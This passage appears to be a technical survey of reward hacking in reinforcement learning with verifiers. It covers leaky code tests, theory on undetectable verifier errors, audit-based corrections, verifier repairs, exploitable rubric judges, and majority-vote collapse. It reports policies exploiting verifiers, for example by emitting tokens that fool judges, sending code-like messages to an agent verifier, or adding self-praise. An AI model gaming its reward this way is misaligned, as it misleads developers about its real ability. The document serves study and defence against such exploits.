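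Two details make this result less reassuring. An audit of all 2,821 programs counted as wrongly rewarded in the main experiment found that only 48% contained real bugs. Many of the others failed because the "hardened" tests were faulty or used inputs that the task didn't allow. So perhaps 7% of rewards went to code that was really wrong. Training also improved the models only slightly, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, whichever tests supplied the reward. A loss of 0.75 points, the upper limit of Zhang's one-sided 95% interval, would be about a third of that improvement.

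### Why didn't the policy exploit the leaky tests?

The policy produced the false positives from the first step, but it had no general way of producing them. A lone "{" can fool a weak judge on any problem, "python" works on any sum, and a list of names works on any set of trains. Every prompt on which such a trick succeeds reinforces the same behaviour, so the updates add up. But a wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP task is useless for the next. In the largest group of persistent errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a search for known hacking techniques found none.

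These programs also resembled honest attempts, so making them more likely probably reinforces much the same skills as rewarding correct programs, which is closer to the "Certainly" case than the "python" case. This is an inference from how the programs looked, because Zhang didn't measure conditional advantage.

Greater scale may either increase or reduce exploitation. A stronger policy might discover a trick that defeats many test suites at once, and in Rajan's audit of programming tasks, a stronger attacker broke more of them. But the arithmetic collapse happened at 1.7 billion parameters, and GPT-5 nano took far more shortcuts than GPT-5. A strong model can find more exploits, but it can also solve more problems without them.

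The effect of training length is just as hard to isolate. The OLMo model began to list names only after about 250 steps, and only the OLMo version with the longest training took shortcuts on the benchmark. Zhang's main runs lasted 400 steps, compared with about 500 for the OLMo run, and the runs with the two other models lasted 800. But a step isn't a fixed amount of training, and the Python runs kept reusing the same 250 tasks. To test whether larger models or longer runs change the results, Zhang proposes tracking the share of groups in which every passing program is wrong. That share should rise during training if a policy is learning to exploit leaky tests.

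## Can exploited errors be detected and repaired?

Zhang's proposed warning sign, the share of groups in which every passing program is wrong, is hard to use in practice because calculating it requires knowing which passing programs are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that if the verifier's verdicts are the only evidence of correctness, no method can guarantee to detect the errors the verifier accepts, or to reduce them without losing correct responses. They also show that checking a sample of the accepted responses can be enough to reverse the damage from these errors.

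### When does the share of errors grow?

The theory assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Let $p_C$ be the probability that the policy writes a correct response and $p_E$ the probability that it writes an incorrect response that the verifier accepts. The expected reward is $p=p_C+p_E$, and the share of errors among accepted responses is $q=p_E/p$.

The policy can improve even as q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, grows. If acceptance rises from 40% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct still rises from 36% to 42%. If acceptance then reaches 70% and q reaches 45%, that share falls to 38.5%, and training has become reward hacking.

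For each kind of response, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction that makes that kind more likely. The subscripts C, E and R stand for correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. In idealised training with exact gradients, q grows when

$$(s_E-s_C)\cdot(s_C-s_R)+q\,\lVert s_E-s_C\rVert^2>0$$

Moya and colleagues call the product on the left *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses. For example, correct answers might be longer than rejected ones, and accepted errors longer still, so an update that favours length helps the errors most. The other term, *hack bias*, is never negative. Accepted errors also earn rewards, so they push the update towards more such errors, and this effect strengthens as their share grows.

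If each kind of response has its own parameter, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so errors' share of accepted responses grows only when it is already more than half. This explains the earlier example, in which 5% of responses were correct and 10% were wrong but always passed.

A language model's parameters affect all kinds of response, so the threshold can be lower. In a small simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, leakage was again −1 but hack bias was 4q. Correctness improved throughout when q started at 10%, improved and then declined when q started at 30%, and declined throughout when q started at 50%. With the same initial acceptance rate and share of errors, changing only the features of the rejected responses could also change whether correctness fell.

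### Two worlds with the same training record

Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of response, A and B. In one possible world only A is correct, and in another only B is. Training starts in both worlds with the same policy, prompts and random numbers. At every step, the policy produces the same responses, the verifier gives them the same rewards, and the algorithm makes the same update. The two runs therefore leave identical records, including every probability and gradient.

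A monitor that uses only this record must give the same verdict on a response in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Even a monitor that guesses at random has an error probability of at least one half in one of the two worlds. Detecting whether any errors exist is no easier. The record would also be the same if A and B were both correct, so the monitor would raise false alarms in that world as often as it raises correct ones in the other two.

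The same argument applies to attempts to control training. An update that makes B rarer without making A rarer helps in the first world and does harm in the second. This is true of both Ackermann and colleagues' gradient penalty and the KL penalty, since neither depends on which accepted responses are correct. A KL penalty does limit how far $p_E$ can move from its value under the reference policy, to at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats this bound is 10 percentage points, but at 2 nats it is 100 points and no longer restricts $p_E$.

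### How much do these results rule out?

The proofs allow any division of the accepted responses into right and wrong, including worlds in which a lone bracket solves an algebra problem and a valid derivation doesn't. The record contains the text of every response, but the monitor can't use knowledge of algebra to interpret it. Real monitors have such knowledge, and Moya and colleagues accept that it can rule out the alternative worlds on which their proofs depend.

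The results therefore don't show that reward hacking is undetectable. A sudden surge in reward can be a useful alarm if genuine progress is usually more gradual, but the record alone can't confirm that assumption. Helff and colleagues' renaming check and Arunkumar and colleagues' audit of selection errors also succeed by using outside information about the task.

The other assumptions matter less here. Allowing the verifier to reject some correct responses only adds possible worlds. The detection arguments also go through training step by step, so they cover ordinary runs with sampled batches.

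Outside knowledge helps but is often not enough. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on artificial hacks by coding agents, in which a language model's average F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten attempts at once. For hacks classed as semantic, the scores were only 0 to 0.4.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a direction in a model's internal activations associated with shortcuts. Reducing the advantage of rollouts that scored high on this direction cut the hacking rate of Phi-4-mini, a small language model, from 99.9% to 24.9%. The share of programming problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. This is one of the few detectors tested as part of training, but it covered only one exploit and required access to the model's activations.

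### Correcting training with audits

An *audit* reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. Let g be the gradient of the reward and h the gradient of $p_E$, which audits make it possible to estimate. Moya and colleagues subtract the part of h that is at right angles to g:

$$\text{update}=g-\lambda\Big(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\Big)$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because the correction is at right angles to g, it doesn't change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Any reduction in the growth of errors therefore becomes an equal increase in the growth of correct responses.

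Suppose there are two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8). Following g alone raises errors at a rate of 0.6 and correct responses at 0.4. The part of h perpendicular to g is (0, 0.8). Subtracting λ times this part from g gives an update of (1, −0.8) when λ = 1, so errors fall at a rate of 0.04 and correct responses rise at 1.04. When λ = 0.5, errors still rise at 0.28.

The guarantee requires audits that cover every error the policy produces, a strong enough correction, and a component of h perpendicular to g. If only some responses can be audited, the method chooses which to audit at random and gives each detected error more weight. For example, if it audits one in four accepted responses, it counts each detected error four times. This makes the estimate correct on average, but a single batch can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

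Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The task was to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a misleading hint that would pass this check. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers, then trained it for 20 rounds on a total of 320 responses. The table shows averages over five seeds on test prompts:

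| Training | Correct | Accepted by verifier | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 69.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Full correction, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 98.9% | 1.7% |
| Full correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 99.5% | 4.4% |
| Subtracting h directly, all audited | 98.4% | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| Subtracting h directly, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 99.5% | 3.4% |

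Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, while full auditing took 293. The right-angle step sped up learning but didn't improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with this step and 65.6% without it.

The simpler version subtracts h once from g, which gives the gradient of the true reward because $p_C=p-p_E$. In the idealised version, this is equivalent to giving the detected errors a reward of zero. Moya and colleagues didn't compare their method with GRPO trained on relabelled rewards, so the benefit may come mostly from the labels rather than from how the correction uses them.

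The task also made auditing unusually effective because copying the hint was a single, common kind of error, the labels were exact, and the test reused rules from training. A rare exploit, or one that auditors also miss, would be harder to correct.

Occasional access to the true reward can be much less effective than random audits. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used an exact verifier on every tenth step of their arithmetic training, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the exact verifier on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. This may be because the flawed verifier reinforces the exploit between the exact steps, whereas random audits can penalise it in every batch.

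### Repairing the verifier

Most practical repairs change the verifier or its tests instead of the update. They address different errors:

| Repair | Target | Cost | What it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model rechecks a rule's rejections | Correct answers in unexpected forms | About 6–26% more training time | The rule's false positives, plus the model's own | Training |
| Fuzzing | Bugs in the verifier's code | Little computation, but stricter rules may reject more correct answers | Failures that nobody generated | Fixed outputs and simple optimisers |
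| Added tests | Wrong programs that pass | Writing and validating tests | Untested behaviour and newly rejected correct programs | Mostly fixed outputs, some training |
| Retraining a judge | Known false positives | Finding examples and fine-tuning | New ways to fool the judge | Training for one method, fixed outputs for another |

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

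### Rechecking rejected answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that a rule-based matcher had rejected. They first measured how often the matcher wrongly rejected answers by having two larger language models reassess the rejected rollouts. Early in training, the matcher found no correct rollout for 50% of prompts, while the larger models found none for only 35%. For many prompts, the matcher had therefore removed the contrast between correct and incorrect rollouts that GRPO needs.

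They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 problems known to produce false rejections. Consulting the small verifier added only 6% to the training time.

| Starting model | Reward | Hard-to-check answers | MATH500 | AMC | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Matcher | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With rechecking | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
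| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Matcher | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | With rechecking | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

The average gains were 2.6 and 2.8 points. For the general model, nearly all the gain came from the 250 questions whose answers are hard to check. The comparison may understate the benefit on the other tests because Xu and colleagues scored those with the original matcher, which can reject correct answers.

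Rechecking only the answers a matcher rejects can't remove the matcher's false positives and may add more. Suppose a matcher rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no incorrect ones. A second model then rechecks the rejected answers and accepts 80% of the correct ones and 3% of the incorrect ones. Youden's index J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, rises from 0.86 to 0.94. But if the policy solves a problem only 5% of the time, 37% of its accepted answers are now incorrect. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report the false positive rate of their small verifier.

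That rate matters because a policy learned to exploit one of Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifiers, which use the same arrangement. A more accurate verifier doesn't always produce a much better policy. xVerify is far more accurate than a standard matcher, but Gupta and Joshi report that using it as the reward improved on the matcher by only 0.8 points. Verifier quality mattered a great deal in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, which reached a best validation reward of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

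### Fuzzing before training

*Fuzzing* means automatically generating awkward inputs to find bugs in software. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to verifiers for arithmetic answers, requests to use software tools, and short programs. For each task, Ray compared a deliberately flawed verifier with a stricter one. The flawed verifiers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong responses, while the stricter ones accepted none.

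Ray found which bugs mattered most by adding checks one at a time. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false positive rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero. For programs, checking returned values instead of printed text cut the false positive rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests removed the remaining false positives. Each check's contribution depends partly on the order in which Ray added the checks.

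These rates don't describe typical verifiers, because Ray designed both the bugs and the inputs that exposed them. Tests of existing software gave less extreme results. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray had marked wrong, all of which contained the right value without a marked final answer. Whether those are errors depends on the required format. A stricter checker rejected all 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third program rejected all 80 faulty tool requests only because it couldn't read any of them, so the test doesn't show how well it judges their content.

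Ray also ran simple optimisers that chose among fixed answer templates. With the flawed arithmetic verifier, one of them earned an average reward of 0.97, although only 15% of its answers passed the strict check. The experiment used no language model, so it shows that such bugs are easy to find by trial and error, but not how often a real policy would learn them. Fuzzing is still a precaution that takes little compute, since Ray's experiments needed neither a GPU nor a training run.

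### Adding tests and retraining judges

New tests need checking too, because most of the model-written tests in Rajan's audit rejected the reference fix. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated repair loop still fixed 9 of the 11 weak tasks for $3.60. They also cite an evaluation of tool-using agents in which hardening the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing the rate of real success. Neither result shows what happens when a policy trains against the repaired tests. In Zhang's training experiment, better tests made almost no difference to the final policy, so the value of a repair also depends on whether the policy would have exploited the weakness.

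For language-model judges, the equivalent repair is to find responses that fool the judge and train it to reject them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026) that tested this during GRPO. Over ten seeds, retraining the judge reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. Across two datasets, it prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. The median number of false positives fell less, from 168 to 40, because the collapsed runs had inflated the original average.

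A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The experiment used one pairing of policy and judge, so it is unclear how well the repair would hold against a stronger policy.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a broader set of bad examples, made by cutting responses short and labelling them as incorrect. This reduced the false-positive rate on a known group of misleading responses to 0.1%, but the test covered only fixed outputs. A policy in training could shift to misleading responses outside that group.

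### An exploited verifier for agents

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for agents that carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. The agent can read freely, but the verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with the actions a human annotator specified. It requires exact matches for details such as an email's identifier and uses a language model to judge text whose wording can vary. It also checks timing and whether the actions happened in an allowed order.

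On 450 hand-labelled attempts, this verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. Prompting a language model to judge the whole attempt gave a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83. Breaking the task into checkable parts therefore removed most of the false positives without changing the underlying 70-billion-parameter model.

An early version of the verifier still failed during reinforcement learning. In search tasks, the only action to check is the message that gives the answer, so the result depends heavily on the language model judge. The policy learned to send increasingly complicated code-like text with no useful answer, and the judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues added a general check on message style, which stopped the exploit in later runs.

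They had also tested the verifier by altering correct sequences of actions in ways that should or shouldn't change its verdict. These tests are quick to run but, as they note, catch only the failures that developers anticipate. The hand-labelled attempts are more realistic, but they came from running various models on the benchmark, not from a policy trained against the verifier.

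## What can replace a verifier when there is no answer key or test?

Most requests to a language model don't come with a list of correct actions like the one the Gaia2 verifier uses. A question about chest pain has many good answers, and a proof in ordinary language has no final number to match. Developers have tried four substitutes for a verifier: a model that scores responses against a list of criteria, agreement among the policy's own answers, the probability the policy gives to a reference answer, and a model trained to find mistakes in proofs. Using the probability of a reference answer still requires an answer key, but not a checker.

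### From criteria to a reward

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good response to one prompt. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and a second model judges whether a response meets each one. The simplest reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, such as avoiding misinformation, have a weight of 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one gets a reward of 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a reference, the formula gives an ordinary 0/1 outcome reward.

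A variant worked better overall, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. They tested the policy on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
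| Judge's rating beside a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Much of the benefit depends on expert knowledge. A rubric that the model wrote without a reference answer did no better than comparing responses directly with a reference answer. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test responses, so the policy may have learned some of that model's preferences as well as how to give better medical answers.

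### Misapplied criteria and missing criteria

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

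Before training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, mostly by accepting too much. The strong judge disagreed on 8% in both subjects. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected, weighted by importance:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
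|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This share can rise without any increase in false credits, because genuine improvements run out. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. False credits rose in the same way in medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

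Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of the mistakes, the judge accepted a response that contained only one of the two things the criterion required. In others, the judge inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted a response that was only on roughly the right topic.

Using a strong judge didn't solve the second problem. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it compared medical responses using the rubrics, but the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without the rubrics. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

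The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true or that forbid something. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Responses grew longer during training and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. Reweighting the rubrics would test whether the imbalance causes the decline.

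A panel of stronger models isn't a perfect standard either. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In each of the four runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The weak judge's reward was still at or near its highest at the end of training. Measuring the gap could help a developer decide when to stop training,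 but it can't reveal a flaw that the rubric doesn't mention.

### Which of a judge's biases does a policy find?

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in eight settings, and it exploited the bias in six, starting between steps 68 and 478. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at step 116 when the bonus was for particular words, step 301 when it was for a particular format and step 478 when it was for self-praise.

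Features that already tended to appear in good responses spread sooner. Six runs can only suggest a pattern, but this one fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger can spread along with the correct responses that contain it. The damage could be large. Medical training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

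### Agreement among the model's own answers

If a question has a short answer but no answer key, the policy can answer it many times, and the most common answer can serve as the label. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses per question to choose the label, then trained on 32 of those responses, giving a reward of 1 to each one that matched the label. They trained on the test questions, without the answers.

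Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. At the start of the AIME run, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the labels were.

Suppose the right answer is 12. Of ten responses, one gives 12, two give 15, and the other seven give seven different wrong numbers. The label is 15, the most common answer. The seven other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly get zero reward. Only the two 15s and the single 12 get the wrong reward, so 70% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

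But these rewards still reinforce a wrong answer. The verifier rejects the correct response and accepts two of the nine wrong ones, so Youden's index J is −0.22. In GRPO, each response of 15 gets an advantage of +2, while the correct response gets −0.5, the same as the scattered errors. The 92% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because with a policy that is right about 13% of the time, giving every response a zero would produce correct rewards about 87% of the time.

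The improvement must therefore come largely from questions where the most common answer is right, and some of what the policy learns there must carry over to the others. The labels also improve as the policy does. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC problems, the trained model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the original model's majority-vote accuracy. Some of the gain may also come from learning to finish responses within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, that model's responses shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 600.

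Majority voting, like random rewards, might also raise scores simply by bringing out answers memorised from contaminated training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B also improved, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, but the largest gains come from the models most suspected of contamination.

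### Why longer training collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain what majority voting does in the long run. If a KL penalty has weight β, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Responses with the majority answer have r = 1 and all others have r = 0. If m is the total probability of the majority answer, its odds therefore change as follows:

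$$\frac{m}{1-m}\;\longrightarrow\;e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{m}{1-m}$$

Suppose β = 1 and a wrong majority answer starts at m = 0.3. If each round reaches this optimum and the next starts from there, m rises to 0.54, 0.76 and 0.90 over three rounds, while a correct answer that began at 0.2 falls to 0.03. Real updates are smaller, but He and colleagues prove that the policy still converges on the initial majority answer if that answer stays in the majority and gains probability at every step.

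Taking more votes corrects only some wrong majority-vote labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes cases where the policy's most probable answer is wrong from cases where a small sample happens to favor a different answer. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one wins 27% of the time with nine votes but only about 5% of the time with 65. When the more likely answer is wrong, extra votes make the wrong label more likely to win.

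In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with majority voting in place of true answers. At first, this matched or beat training with true answers on three tests, but then accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. The researchers varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

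Rewards based on the model's confidence also failed. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the policy learned to write very short responses, because each extra token lowers that probability. When the reward was low average uncertainty per token, the policy repeated itself. Confidence can also be misleading before any such training. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* that on programming problems GPT-OSS-120B solved less than 20% of the time, its wrong answers had higher average confidence than its correct ones.

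Small training sets are an exception. Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. Accuracy on AIME and AMC problems rose even when He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly every majority answer was wrong. They suggest that a policy can memorise a few answers without changing much else. Consistent with this, the policy moved about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. This may be why majority voting works in *TTRL*, where the training set is a small test.

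A stable average can hide losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi report in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while average accuracy held steady or rose. The models had become more reliable on problems they already tended to get right.

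### The probability of a reference answer

Sometimes there is a reference answer but no good way to compare a response with it. One solution is to let the policy write its reasoning z and then calculate the probability that it would give the reference answer a*, instead of sampling an answer. Gupta and Joshi describe two such methods, VeriFree and RLPR.

VeriFree uses that probability as the reward. To compare it with exact matching, split a response into reasoning z and answer a. For a fixed z, a sampled answer earns 1 with probability π(a* | x, z) and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is that same probability. Averaging over the reasoning gives

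$$\mathbb{E}_{z,a}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a=a^*\}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(a^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

The left side is the expected exact-match reward and the right side is the expected VeriFree reward. They are equal for every policy, so their gradients are equal too. Estimates of the right side are less noisy because they average the reward over possible answers instead of sampling one answer. VeriFree also distinguishes between failed attempts. If two lines of reasoning would lead to the reference answer 1% and 20% of the time, exact matching will usually give both 0, while VeriFree gives them 0.01 and 0.20.

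The equality also means that VeriFree has the same false negatives as exact matching. Suppose the reference is π/4 and, after sound reasoning, the policy would write 45° with probability 0.90 and π/4 with probability 0.05. The reward is 0.05, although 95% of its answers would be correct. VeriFree's reward and the exact-match reward match the true reward only when a single form of the answer counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers to VeriFree helped only slightly.

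RLPR averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the product is 0.008 and the average is 0.60. One unlikely token therefore no longer reduces the reward to almost zero. However, the average, unlike the product, does not equal the expected reward under exact matching, and a response can earn a substantial reward even if the unlikely token is the one that matters.

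Gupta and Joshi report an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90 for RLPR's score on general questions, compared with 0.69 for a model-based verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based one. The area is the chance that a correct response outscores an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The result is strong for a signal that needs no separate verifier, but it measures ranking on a fixed set of responses. Neither method helps with an essay or a long proof, where the probability of reproducing one particular text is a poor measure of quality.

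### Verifiers that learn to check proofs

A proof can contain a fatal gap and still reach a true conclusion, so the reward has to depend on the argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) trains a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. He et al. cite it as an example of rewards from self-verification.

The verifier first learns from proofs that human experts have scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. It lists the flaws it finds and gives a score, and its reward is higher the closer that score is to the experts'. The verifier can still get a high reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while citing flaws that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore also trained it in *meta-verification*, which means checking whether the flaws listed in a written assessment are real and justify the score. The result of that check became part of the verifier's reward.

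The proof-writing model, or generator, then trains with the verifier's score as its reward. It also assesses its own proof and is rewarded for an accurate assessment, so it receives a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it.

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. To label a new proof, the system runs the verifier many times and then checks each reported flaw by meta-verification. A proof gets a low score only if meta-verification confirms enough of these reports, and full marks only if it confirms none. These labels train the next verifier, and in the final rounds they replaced human labels entirely.

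This keeps the verifier ahead of the generator by using more computation for checking than a single reward would allow. If one run finds a particular flaw 20% of the time, 16 independent runs will find it at least once 97% of the time. Meta-verification is essential because if each run also had a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, 56% of perfect proofs would receive at least one false report. With extensive search at test time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

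The weak point is a flaw that the verifier has no chance of detecting. Repeated checks will all miss it, and the proof will enter the training data with a full score. Lean would reject such a proof, but the proof must first be translated into Lean's formal language.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* also describes training a language model as a judge that can keep up with the policy it scores. The judge first learns on tasks with checkable answers, then supplies rewards on tasks that may have no answer key by comparing several responses at a time. The paper reports that a judge trained on the current policy's responses worked better than one trained on other responses, and better than GPT-OSS-120B with only a prompt.

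Self-checking works best where checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters judged their own solutions. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the judge, but accuracy then recovered and true performance kept rising. The smaller base model learned with only one of two judging prompts, while its instruction-tuned version learned with both.

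### A few outside checks

Majority voting fails on questions where the most common answer is wrong, so checking that answer could prevent much of the damage. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) sample eight responses to a question, take the most common answer, and try to prove it correct in Lean, so each group of eight needs only one check. If the proof succeeds, responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

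They trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems. These are averages over nine tests of mathematics, coding and general skills:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | JURY-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

For the smallest model, the check closed 95% of the gap between training on majority votes and training on true answers. The tie in the last row depends on the mix of tests. Training on true answers scored 18.3% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 13.8% for JURY-RL. JURY-RL made up the difference on other tests, mainly one of general knowledge.

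When no proof is found, JURY-RL sets aside the majority answer and rewards each remaining answer by its share of the remaining votes. Suppose five responses give the unproved majority answer, two agree on another, and one gives a third. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are about −0.03 for each of the five, +1.20 for each of the two and −2.26 for the last. The method therefore favours the second most common answer, which is risky because the checking system fails to confirm 12% of correct answers. But for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it did better than giving no reward in these cases, an approach that averaged 33.48.

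Another comparison casts doubt on how precise these figures are. Chen and colleagues tested a variant that rewarded the majority answer even when the proof failed. By their formula, this is the same as plain majority voting, because the majority answer gets a reward of 1 either way. Yet the variant averaged 28.26 for the smallest model and 34.16 for the largest, 4.4 and 7.3 points below plain majority voting. These gaps must come from chance or some detail of the set-up, and they are larger than JURY-RL's lead over majority voting. They are consistent with majority voting being unstable and collapsing in some runs but not others. Measuring the benefit of the proof check would require several runs of each method with different random seeds.

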